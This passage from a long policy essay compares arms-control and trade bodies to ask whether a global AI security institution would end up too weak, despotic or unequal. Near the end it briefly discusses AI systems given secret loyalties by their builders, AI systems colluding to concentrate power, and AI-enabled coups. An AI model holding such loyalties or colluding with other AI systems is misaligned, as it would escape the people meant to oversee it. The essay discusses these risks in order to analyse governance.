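Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse some of these powers for authoritarian ends, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they say, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with little public oversight. Comparing the institution with what would happen without it is fair, and Kant did the same when he weighed a world monarchy against the risk of war. But the comparison depends on their forecast, and a reader who doubts that superintelligence is close, or that so few people would control it, has much less reason to accept the risk of a powerful institution that most of the world could not restrain.

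## A global AI security institution with too many checks

No existing international body comes close to the universal monarchy that Kant feared. The more common complaint is that they can't act when a member objects. Governments have banned biological and chemical weapons, sent inspectors to nuclear sites and set up a court for trade disputes, and each time someone has blocked part of the work. Vetoes explain only some of these failures, so better voting rules might not be enough to protect an AI security institution.

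### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the weakest of these arrangements. As Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, it has 189 member countries but no independent inspectors to check whether they comply. The Soviet Union joined at the start but kept a large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

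The check here is the need for consensus. A working group is nearing the end of a four-year effort to strengthen the convention. Its agenda includes compliance and verification along with six other subjects. After the group's August 2026 session, delegates had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had made progress on a mechanism for keeping up with new science. But some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports.

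In a process like this, a government that dislikes inspections can block them without voting against them, by talking until the time runs out. A long agenda makes this easier, because each extra subject gives some government another reason to withhold consent. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including attacks on agriculture and risks that AI creates. That may be right about the threats, but covering all of them would make the agenda longer.

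### Inspectors who cannot get in

The IAEA has inspectors, and no country can veto its board's decisions. But the inspectors can't enter a site unless the government that controls it lets them.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. The full extent of the programme came to light only after Iraq lost the war and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a country gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places beyond its declared sites at short notice. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

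Iran has kept the agency out of its main nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them. More strikes followed in a war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station but not the damaged sites, where they last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency estimates that this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The uranium figure dates from June 2025, and the agency does not know how much Iran has now or where it is.

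Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that on 13 November 2026 the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return. Two days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that an inspection would really be meant to see how well American weapons had worked.

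The dispute reached the IAEA's board on 19 November. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

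Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the agency did lose information because of the attacks. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

An AI treaty that allowed members to bomb suspected data centres, as the MIRI draft does, could run into the same problem. An attack might destroy the computers, but it would also give the target government a reason to shut inspectors out. A trained AI model would be much harder to trace afterwards than 440 kilograms of uranium, because someone could copy it onto a few portable drives.

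### A court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how one member's veto can stop a court from working. WTO panels rule on trade disputes, and either side can appeal to its court, the Appellate Body. Members appoint the court's judges by consensus, so the United States has been able to block new appointments, and the court has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time that they start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again.

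A country that loses a WTO case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that cannot hear the appeal. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 of these "appeals into the void".

The WTO's founders had guarded against vetoes elsewhere. If no one appeals, a panel's ruling takes effect unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. The rule for appointments, though seemingly administrative, was enough to undo this protection. In an AI institution, the rules for choosing a director, passing a budget and hiring inspectors could matter as much as the rules for ordering an inspection.

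The American explanation is that the judges had been creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to. American officials count 56 examples between 2000 and 2019 and say nobody did anything about them. Other members may dispute the examples, but when a government believes an international body is exceeding its powers and milder corrections don't work, it may use whatever check can shut the body down. Weak control over a body's individual decisions can therefore lead to its paralysis later.

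The WTO still does useful work. Despite the paralysis, members had brought 55 new disputes by October 2026. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a "myth" that the system wasn't functioning. Many countries choose not to appeal. Others, including China, Brazil and the European Union, have had their own arrangement for hearing appeals since 2020.

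A side agreement like this would do less for AI safety. Brazil and the European Union can settle a dispute between them without the United States, but a limit on dangerous AI training would achieve much less if the United States didn't take part.

### An inspection that almost nobody can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a rule that makes inspections very hard to block. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that country has declared it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lays down the procedure:

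1. The country that suspects a violation sends a request, with its reasons, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three quarters of all council members, and neither the accusing nor the accused country can vote.
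3. The OPCW's Director-General notifies the accused country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.
4. The inspectors report what they found and how much access they had, and the council decides whether anyone broke the rules.

The council has 41 members, and 31 would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. Absences and abstentions therefore help the inspection go ahead. If both countries in the dispute were on the council, 39 members could vote. If each decided by tossing a coin, the chance of 31 votes against the inspection would be about 1 in 7,000. Governments often vote in blocs, so the real chance may be higher, but an accused country would still need a very large bloc.

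*Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (UNIDIR, 2023) explains that the convention's drafters avoided a consensus rule because suspected violations need quick decisions, which such a rule could easily have blocked.

An accused country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection but can use "managed access" to limit what inspectors see, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The country may, for example, protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. AI companies would probably want similar protection for their trade secrets. British officials who ran trial inspections at their government's sites concluded that, with careful preparation, they could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

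### Why nobody asks

No government requested a challenge inspection in the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and none is known to have requested one since. The United States did not request one even though it had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and neither did Cuba, which had accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay.

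Tucker gives several reasons for not requesting an inspection. A request is a serious political step, it might reveal how the accusing country got its intelligence, and the accused country might retaliate with a request of its own. The inspection might also be inconclusive. It can last only 84 hours unless the accused country agrees to more, and inspectors are unlikely to find anything as clear as a shell filled with nerve gas. If they found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the treaty might look weaker.

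A power can deter people even if it is rarely used, as ostracism did in Athens, but the Athenians still exiled someone occasionally. According to Tucker, some officials and analysts worry that challenge inspections would lose all credibility if nobody ever requested one.

Later events suggest they were right to worry. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, when Syria was already a member, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent on British soil in 2018 and toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. The threat of a challenge inspection did not stop Syria from using weapons it had promised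 to give up, although these inspections were designed for suspicious sites and were never the obvious way to investigate a gas attack.

The rules could not make Bashar al-Assad give up all his chemical weapons, but the government that replaced him has been working with the OPCW to get rid of what remains. Britain welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

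The OPCW may now have to pause this work because it is short of money. On 23 November 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to unpaid American contributions. The gap is only about €21 million, but Dallafior said operational activities would stop in December while the organisation took stock. A large contributor can hold up an inspectorate's work by paying late, without casting a vote.

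An AI institution could avoid some of these problems. If it chose sites for inspection at random, no government would have to accuse another or reveal what its spies knew, and nobody would have a particular reason to retaliate. A reserve fund could cover a year or two of late payments. Neither measure would help if a government refused to let inspectors in.

### How far voting rules could help

| Body | What is missing | Who can cause this | Would a different voting rule help? |
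|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Inspectors | Any member that withholds consent | Yes, but members would first have to agree to change the rule |
| IAEA in Iran | Access to the bombed sites | Iran | No |
| WTO Appellate Body | Judges | Any member, in practice the United States | Yes |
| OPCW | Requests for challenge inspections, and money | Members that don't ask, and large contributors that don't pay | No |

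The consensus rule lets a powerful member block appointments to the WTO's court. Abolishing the rule would remove that block but wouldn't make the member less powerful. A majority vote could fill the court immediately, but the United States might then ignore the court's rulings or leave, and the organisation could do little about either.

Voting rules still matter. Many governments are neither determined to cheat nor strong enough to defy everyone else, and a good default rule can settle what happens when one of them would rather avoid an inspection. The chemical weapons rule is a much better model for an AI institution than a rule that requires both great powers to approve every visit. It would be most useful against middle powers and least useful against the United States and China, which own most of the hardware.

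### A paper institution or an absent one

If governments founded an AI security institution and then blocked it, it would resemble a Paper Leviathan. It would have a charter, a headquarters and formal authority over AI developers, but it couldn't enforce its decisions.

The match isn't exact, because a Paper Leviathan also escapes control by society. The members of a blocked institution would control it tightly, much as Lebanon's communal leaders control the Lebanese state, though ordinary people might have little influence over it. In Mann's scheme it would belong with the Absent Leviathans, because its leaders could neither decide alone nor carry out what they decided. "Paper" is still the more useful name, because an institution that exists on paper can mislead people in ways a missing one can't.

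The cause of the weakness would differ too. Some of Colombia's politicians benefited from the weakness of the state they ran. The officials running an AI institution would probably want it to work, and most of the resistance would come from the countries it was supposed to inspect, so in the terms of Acemoglu's lecture it would be stunted from the bottom.

Those countries could have different motives. One government might fear that inspectors would pass its companies' secrets to a rival, and managed access and mixed teams of inspectors might reassure it. Another might want the institution to stay weak because its own companies were ahead in AI, and no safeguard would change its mind. The two would be hard to tell apart, since a government that benefits from weak rules can always claim to be worried about secrets. One test would be to offer the safeguards and see whether the government's objections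 changed.

If governments never set up an institution, the world will have something closer to an Absent Leviathan, in which order depends on promises and reputation, roughly as it does today.

### Pledges and reputation

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

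Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on the most advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This gives the two governments a way to warn each other but doesn't require either to allow inspections.

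AI companies have also made promises that depend on one another. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Arrangements like these can work under the right conditions. In the Akan villages that Bonnat described, people knew one another, heard the evidence in public and needed their neighbours' help. The leading AI companies are few, watch one another closely and compete for the same researchers. A company that broke a public promise might lose staff, customers and the goodwill of governments. The evaluators could help by revealing broken promises, which damage a company's reputation only if other people find out about them.

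But an Akan who defied the village could also face the combined force of his neighbours, and AI companies have no comparable force to use against a rival that breaks its word. They can criticise the rival, or break their own promises in return, which would make matters worse. If one company came to believe another was cheating, it would start to see its own restraint as a serious mistake.

A company that chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor may see has much control over what counts as keeping its promise. The six companies and two governments can also change these arrangements without asking anyone else. A farmer in Kenya who might suffer from an AI disaster has no say in them, just as the Luba girl Bwanikwa had none in the custom that made her a slave.

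Voluntary promises do have the advantage of being faster to make than a treaty. The companies and governments made all of these within a month, whereas the biological weapons talks have taken four years and created no inspectors.

### False assurance

A paper institution can be worse than none if people believe it is working. If its inspectors find nothing, there may be nothing to find, or they may have been unable to look in the right place.

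Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is hiding a forbidden AI project. Good inspectors would find nine out of ten such projects and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden project falls to about 1 per cent. Suppose instead that inspectors can visit only the data centres that the country has declared, and so would find just one hidden project in ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. A government that mistook the weak inspection for a strong one would underestimate the danger by a factor of about eight.

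Iraq before 1991 was such a case, since visits to declared sites revealed little about activity elsewhere. With AI, the mistake could lead governments to spend less on their own intelligence, or to delay national laws because an international body seemed to be handling the problem. Companies that opposed regulation would have a reason to encourage this belief.

An inspectorate can reduce the risk by admitting what it doesn't know. The IAEA has done this in Iran. In its account of the agency's position, Libnanews notes that the lack of access is a gap in control, not proof that Iran has diverted any uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly requires this kind of honesty, since a challenge inspection's final report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. An AI institution could regularly publish a list of the sites it had asked to visit but couldn't.

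In the OPCW's early years, many governments failed to pass the required laws or submit the required declarations. According to UNIDIR, the organisation avoided calling this "non-compliance" so as not to create political animosity, and treated it as a problem that the countries needed help with. That was reasonable for late paperwork, but it would be dangerous for an AI security institution to respond the same way if a country failed to declare a large training run.

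Voluntary arrangements carry some of the same risk. The term "external auditor" sounds reassuring even when a company lets the auditor see very little. But most people understand that a pledge isn't binding, and they are more likely to assume that a treaty with its own inspectors has solved the problem.

### The case for starting weak

There is still a good case for founding a weak institution. It can collect information that nobody else has, give rival governments practice in working together, and take on more powers later.

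The OPCW did all three. At the end of 1999 almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, and the United States had been late with both its legislation and its industry declaration. OPCW staff visited governments to help them, and sometimes collected declarations on the spot. In 2003 members gave themselves two years to put their national laws in order. That was not enough time, so in 2005 they agreed on further measures. Even a body with stronger powers would have needed the same declarations before it could use those powers.

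Until 2018, the OPCW could say whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. That year, under pressure from Western countries, it set up a team to identify the perpetrators, and in April 2020 the team blamed Syria for the attacks on Lataminah. Nuclear inspectors gained their stronger protocol in a similar way after Iraq.

Even a body that can't enter the sites it monitors may learn something useful. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no sign since June 2025 of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. This gives governments more to go on than Iran's own assurances would, though it doesn't account for the missing uranium.

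A well-written treaty can also allow for new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet, though routine inspections cover a narrower list. An AI treaty could similarly ban a dangerous purpose in general terms and leave the details, such as limits on the size of training runs, to rules that officials can update.

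These examples also show that states usually strengthen such institutions only after a serious failure. The Additional Protocol came after Iraq had nearly fooled everyone, and the OPCW's investigators came after repeated gas attacks. The world survived both failures and had time to respond, which might not be true of the worst AI disasters.

Weak institutions don't always get stronger. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors after more than fifty years, and the WTO's court started out strong and then lost its power. The OPCW did get stronger, but it didn't have a team that could name perpetrators until 21 years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect.

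An AI institution might not have that long. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third every year, a project that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the MIRI draft would allow outside declared facilities, could do that in about three days. The draft's ban on efficiency research would help little, because an institution too weak to inspect a data centre could hardly police what researchers work on.

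The founders of a weak institution could make delay less likely by writing the next steps into its charter. For example, members might agree in advance that inspectors would gain the right to visit undeclared sites after three years unless three quarters of the members voted against it. A government that wanted to keep the institution weak could not block this change just by withholding consent. It would have to oppose the change openly and find enough allies to vote it down, though it could still leave the institution or refuse to let inspectors in.

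## A global AI security institution with too few checks

Governments that have seen one member hold up inspections, judges or a budget might decide to found an AI security institution without vetoes. The United States proposed this for nuclear weapons in 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, its delegate Baruch (1946) asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority that would control atomic energy and punish countries that broke its rules. Under the UN Charter, all five great powers had to agree to a punishment, so any of them could veto its own. Baruch proposed to remove the veto for atomic matters only. Evatt, in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, relayed the key sentence to Australia's prime minister: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

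The speech was well received, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". In October Baruch still said the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*. The United States would also reduce its arsenal only in stages, as international control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the abstention to Soviet unwillingness to give up the veto, although the stated reason was that the plan did not ban the bomb.

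Keeping the veto might not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan would also have been one-sided at first. The United States alone had atomic bombs and would have kept some until a late stage, so nobody could have forced it to accept punishment.

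### Bostrom's case for strong powers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason to want institutions this powerful. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

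Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that somebody will want to cause devastation. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

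Motives are hard to change, so Bostrom concentrates on "preventive policing" of individuals, for dangers that one person can create at home, and "global governance" of states, for cases where a few powerful actors each have a reason to do something ruinous. His example of the second is an AI race in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes bigger risks. Watching ordinary citizens more closely would do little about such a race, and Bostrom thinks it could even worsen conflict between states.

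As long as dangerous AI projects need large numbers of expensive chips, his argument supports a body that can overrule governments and companies, but not one that watches everybody. The case for watching everybody gets stronger as these projects need fewer chips.

Bostrom also thinks it would be risky to wait for a clear threat. Countries can take decades to agree, and a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that someone might use the system to impose totalitarian rule. But building it carefully in calm times might also keep governments from building a much worse one in a panic.

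His paper gives no overall verdict, and it says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, which he considers well known. It also supports only a narrow set of powers, enough to prevent the very worst outcomes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares the AI debate to the debate between Alexander Hamilton, who thought the United States would fracture without central control of currency, defence and commerce, and Thomas Jefferson, who wanted to spread authority out to protect liberty. Hamilton's side got a government with strong powers over a limited list of subjects. But Americans could vote that government out, and nobody has proposed a practical way for the world's population to do the same to an AI security institution.

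### The argument for despotism

The main objection to a strong and unchecked body is that it would become a Despotic Leviathan. The argument has four premises:

- The body needs powers of surveillance and enforcement to do its job.
- Its emergency mandate lets it keep its evidence and decisions secret.
- No rival is strong enough to restrain it.
- AI systems allow its leaders to act with the help of very few people.

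If all of these are true, the body would be despotic in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, even if its leaders meant well.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) make a similar argument about national governments in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They think that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do nearly all mental work as well as skilled people, it could push a free country out of Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor in either direction. Officials could use AGI to watch and control everyone, which leads towards a Despotic Leviathan, or private groups could use it to escape or overwhelm the government, which leads towards an Absent one.

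A free country has courts, elections and a press that might push back against its government. A new global body would have none of its own, so it could become despotic more easily. But it would also start without an army or a tax base, so it would have to gain more power before it could dominate anyone.

### Watching data centres and watching people

Some surveillance is unavoidable, because the institution could not stop AI developers without seeing what they were doing. How much this threatens liberty depends on whom the institution has to watch.

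Bullock and colleagues worry about "perfect enforcement", in which cheap monitoring catches every small breach of a rule. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions, where police officers use their discretion about whether to penalise them. Once software was driving the car, regulators could see every instance. Many laws would be oppressive if enforced this strictly, because lawmakers wrote them expecting some leniency.

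This is a fairly small worry for a rule about large data centres. Their owners are rich companies and governments that can argue over the details, and few people would mind if inspectors caught every breach. It would be a serious worry for a rule about what researchers may study or what people may run on their own computers.

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is at the far end of this range. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Even very accurate software would flag many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to destroy a city. One in a million would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the software caught all of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every person willing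 to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities.

He suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system works, and each official sees only what the task requires. Requiring every party to agree would bring back the veto, but requiring a majority could work much better. Suppose three of five independent keyholders must approve a search, and each approves 90 per cent of justified searches and 10 per cent of unjustified ones. About 99 per cent of justified searches would then go ahead, along with fewer than 1 per cent of unjustified ones. If all five had to agree, only about 59 per cent of justified searches would go ahead.

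This arrangement depends on the keyholders being independent. If all three answered to the same government, that government could approve any search it liked. But the example shows that founders don't have to choose between a helpless body and an uncontrolled one, at least for decisions they can divide up this way.

### Secrecy and the sanctions list

An AI security institution would have good reasons to keep some things secret. If its inspectors found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to cheat. Bostrom makes the same point about nuclear physics. If bombs had been easy to make, the American government might have had to close physics departments without telling anyone why.

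But he also says in a note that a government that defends drastic actions by citing secret information may become "dangerously unaccountable". This concern was part of why *The Progressive*, an American magazine, decided in the late 1970s to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, objected to a few experts being able to declare subjects off limits.

The UN's terrorism sanctions show how secrecy can spread to things that are not dangerous to know. Under a 1999 Security Council resolution, a committee kept a list of people and organisations whose money governments had to freeze. The list included Yassin Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, and the Al Barakaat International Foundation. The European Union froze their funds too, and they went to court. According to Statewatch (2012), the judges found that the EU's Council had never told them what the evidence against them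 was, and that their rights of defence "were patently not respected".

The European Court of Justice struck down the European regulation that froze the money, in a judgment summarised in its *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008). It also claimed the power to review European measures that carry out Security Council resolutions. According to Tridimas's *Terrorism and the ECJ* (2009), the court reasoned that UN resolutions are binding in international law but cannot take precedence over the European Community's own standards for protecting fundamental rights.

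The case supports the premise about secrecy. Some intelligence about terrorism has to stay secret, but Kadi did not even get a summary he could answer. An AI institution that accused a laboratory of hiding a project might be just as reluctant to explain itself.

The case also counts against the premise that nobody can restrain such a body. The Security Council had to rely on European governments to freeze money in Europe, so a European court could obstruct it. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests to be taken off the list. The judgment was probably one reason, though others had criticised the list for years.

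This protection was slow and patchy. The court could not remove a name from the UN's own list, and Kadi stayed on it until 2012. People whose money was in countries without strong courts had little chance of a similar ruling. An AI body that relied on national governments to seize chips would face courts only in some countries.

### Kosovo under the United Nations

People in Kosovo had less protection against an international authority than Kadi did. The United Nations took over administering the territory after the 1999 war. The head of the UN mission, UNMIK, could make laws and run the government, and residents could not vote him out.

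People in Kosovo could complain to an ombudsperson, who travelled around the territory to hear them. Human Rights Watch reported that many complaints were about property and displacement, and that a European advisory committee considered the office the most accessible option for people who said they had suffered discrimination. In 2006, however, UNMIK restricted the ombudsperson to complaints against Kosovo's own institutions.

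UNMIK set up a separate panel in March 2006 to review complaints against itself, but the panel's members did not meet until about twenty months later, in November 2007, according to the Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual report 2008*. The panel could only give advice. The Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual report 2014* records that the UN was still refusing to pay any compensation to people whose rights the panel found UNMIK had violated.

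UNMIK's police and the NATO-led troops in Kosovo also had immunity from local courts. Human Rights Watch's *Better Late Than Never* (2007) explains that only the country that had sent them could take action, usually after they had gone home. People who complained could rarely find out what had happened. An emergency administration can also easily outlast the emergency. Human Rights Watch expected UNMIK to close by the end of 2007, but the panel was still dealing with it in 2014.

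Taking checks away from an institution does not by itself make it strong. UNMIK was free from local control but not especially capable. In March 2004, riots spread across Kosovo for two days. Nineteen people died, and rioters burned hundreds of homes, mostly belonging to Serbs. The UN police and the troops struggled to restore order. UNMIK had formal authority, weak enforcement and little restraint from the people it governed, so it looks more like a Paper Leviathan than a despotic one.

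Kosovo also shows that a claim that an institution has "no rival" must specify who cannot restrain it. Residents could not restrain UNMIK, but governments could withdraw their police and soldiers whenever they liked. An AI body that relied on great powers for its inspectors, money and force would be in the same position.

That would change if the institution owned what it needed. Bostrom suggests that a global authority could keep some nuclear weapons to deter any country from secretly rebuilding its own. A body with such weapons, or with switches that could turn off countries' chips, would be much harder to restrain. It could also be hard to restrain if the great powers behind it stopped competing and cooperated against everyone else, as Gilgamesh and Enkidu did.

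### Acting with fewer people

Even the worst rulers have needed many people's help. Mao could not have taken peasants' grain during the Great Leap Forward without officials in every commune. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers' power, because a small group that controlled it would need fewer soldiers and civil servants to cooperate.

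Anyone whose help is needed to carry out an order has a kind of informal veto. Suppose an unlawful order requires 20 officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is only about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only three people are needed, that chance rises to 73 per cent.

The protection was never quite that good, because people don't decide independently whether to refuse. The organisers of Rwanda's genocide needed a great many helpers and found them. Where people have learned to obey, putting more of them in the chain of command adds little protection.

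Bullock and colleagues see a similar danger inside government offices. Human officials have loyalties of their own, and it is unclear whether AI systems could have the same commitments. Bullock and colleagues expect that very few people would end up making the decisions if a government replaced officials with AI systems and made no deliberate effort to give others a say.

The premise applies to some of a global AI body's tasks more than others. AI systems could already read inspection reports, compare chip records and look for suspicious patterns in electricity use, but a raid on a guarded data centre would still need armed people. The premise is most convincing for digital enforcement, because a few people with access to remote switches could shut down a country's computers without soldiers.

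This power might lie with whoever built the institution's AI systems rather than with its leaders, because the builders could give the systems a secret loyalty. *AI-enabled coups* names the heads of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt a takeover. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for such loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A global body could do both, though few companies make the best systems and most of them are in two countries.

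*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) goes further and proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which AI systems jointly restrain any that misbehave. It accepts that these systems might collude or concentrate power. If they did, they might not need anybody's agreement, so the problem would no longer be that too few people had to agree to an order.

AI could also help people resist the institution. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which governments use AI to see more and private groups use it to hide more. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, argues that as such abilities spread, smaller coalitions will be able to cause targeted political disruption. Such a coalition might try to seize the institution, or might sabotage it if the institution had become despotic. Being vulnerable to a few hackers wouldn't make the institution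 accountable to the public, and it would give the institution a good excuse to demand more secrecy and surveillance.

### Why its controllers might keep it weak

The argument for despotism depends on whoever runs the institution wanting it to be capable, and the governments behind it might not want that. They could free it from outside checks and still give it too little money and staff. It would then be stunted from the top, as Acemoglu said of states whose rulers gain from weakness.

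A founding government might want a weak body for several reasons. Its own companies may be ahead in AI and want no interference. A body with its own satellites, inspectors and intelligence might find something embarrassing or make decisions its founders disliked. A weak body would also give the government an excuse not to pass new laws at home.

The immunity rules in Kosovo fit this pattern to some extent. Each country that sent police or soldiers kept the power to discipline them, which protected the contributing countries but left the UN mission with less control over the people who worked for it. The case is suggestive at best, because a country can want to protect its own staff without wanting the whole mission to fail.

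The institution's directors might want more power and not get it. From outside, it would look much like an institution blocked by countries that feared inspection, but removing vetoes would not help, because the people who wanted it weak would already be in charge.

### Strict with the weak and powerless against the strong

An institution could also be despotic towards some countries and powerless against others. The Security Council works somewhat like this. In November 1990 it authorised the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Each of the five permanent members can use its veto to protect itself, and often its friends, while other countries have to hope that one of the five takes their side.

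Baruch wanted to remove this inequality from the rules, but he could not have removed the inequality of power behind them. If the institution had no vetoes but depended on American and Chinese inspectors, data and troops, nobody would carry out an inspection that a majority ordered in Nevada, though the majority could probably enforce the same order in Kenya.

Bostrom's hypothesis allows for this kind of arrangement. He notes that one dominant superpower could provide the necessary control by imposing it on everyone else. That control would not have to be legitimate. A global AI institution might then be little more than the legal form through which one superpower, or two together, governed other countries' use of AI.

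Unequal enforcement could leave most dangerous AI projects running. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's computing power. If dangerous projects were spread in proportion to computing power, a body that stopped all of them outside those two countries and none inside would stop only about one in ten. It would dominate the countries that posed the least danger and rely on the good sense of the US and Chinese governments to control the remaining projects.

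The two governments might restrain themselves, or each other, for reasons unrelated to the institution. If so, an unequal institution could still be useful, because it would stop reckless projects from moving to countries with weaker rules. People in those countries would be safer but would have no say.

### Telling the outcomes apart

All three outcomes could come from the same charter, so the text of the treaty won't show which one has happened. The institution's behaviour in difficult cases is better evidence:

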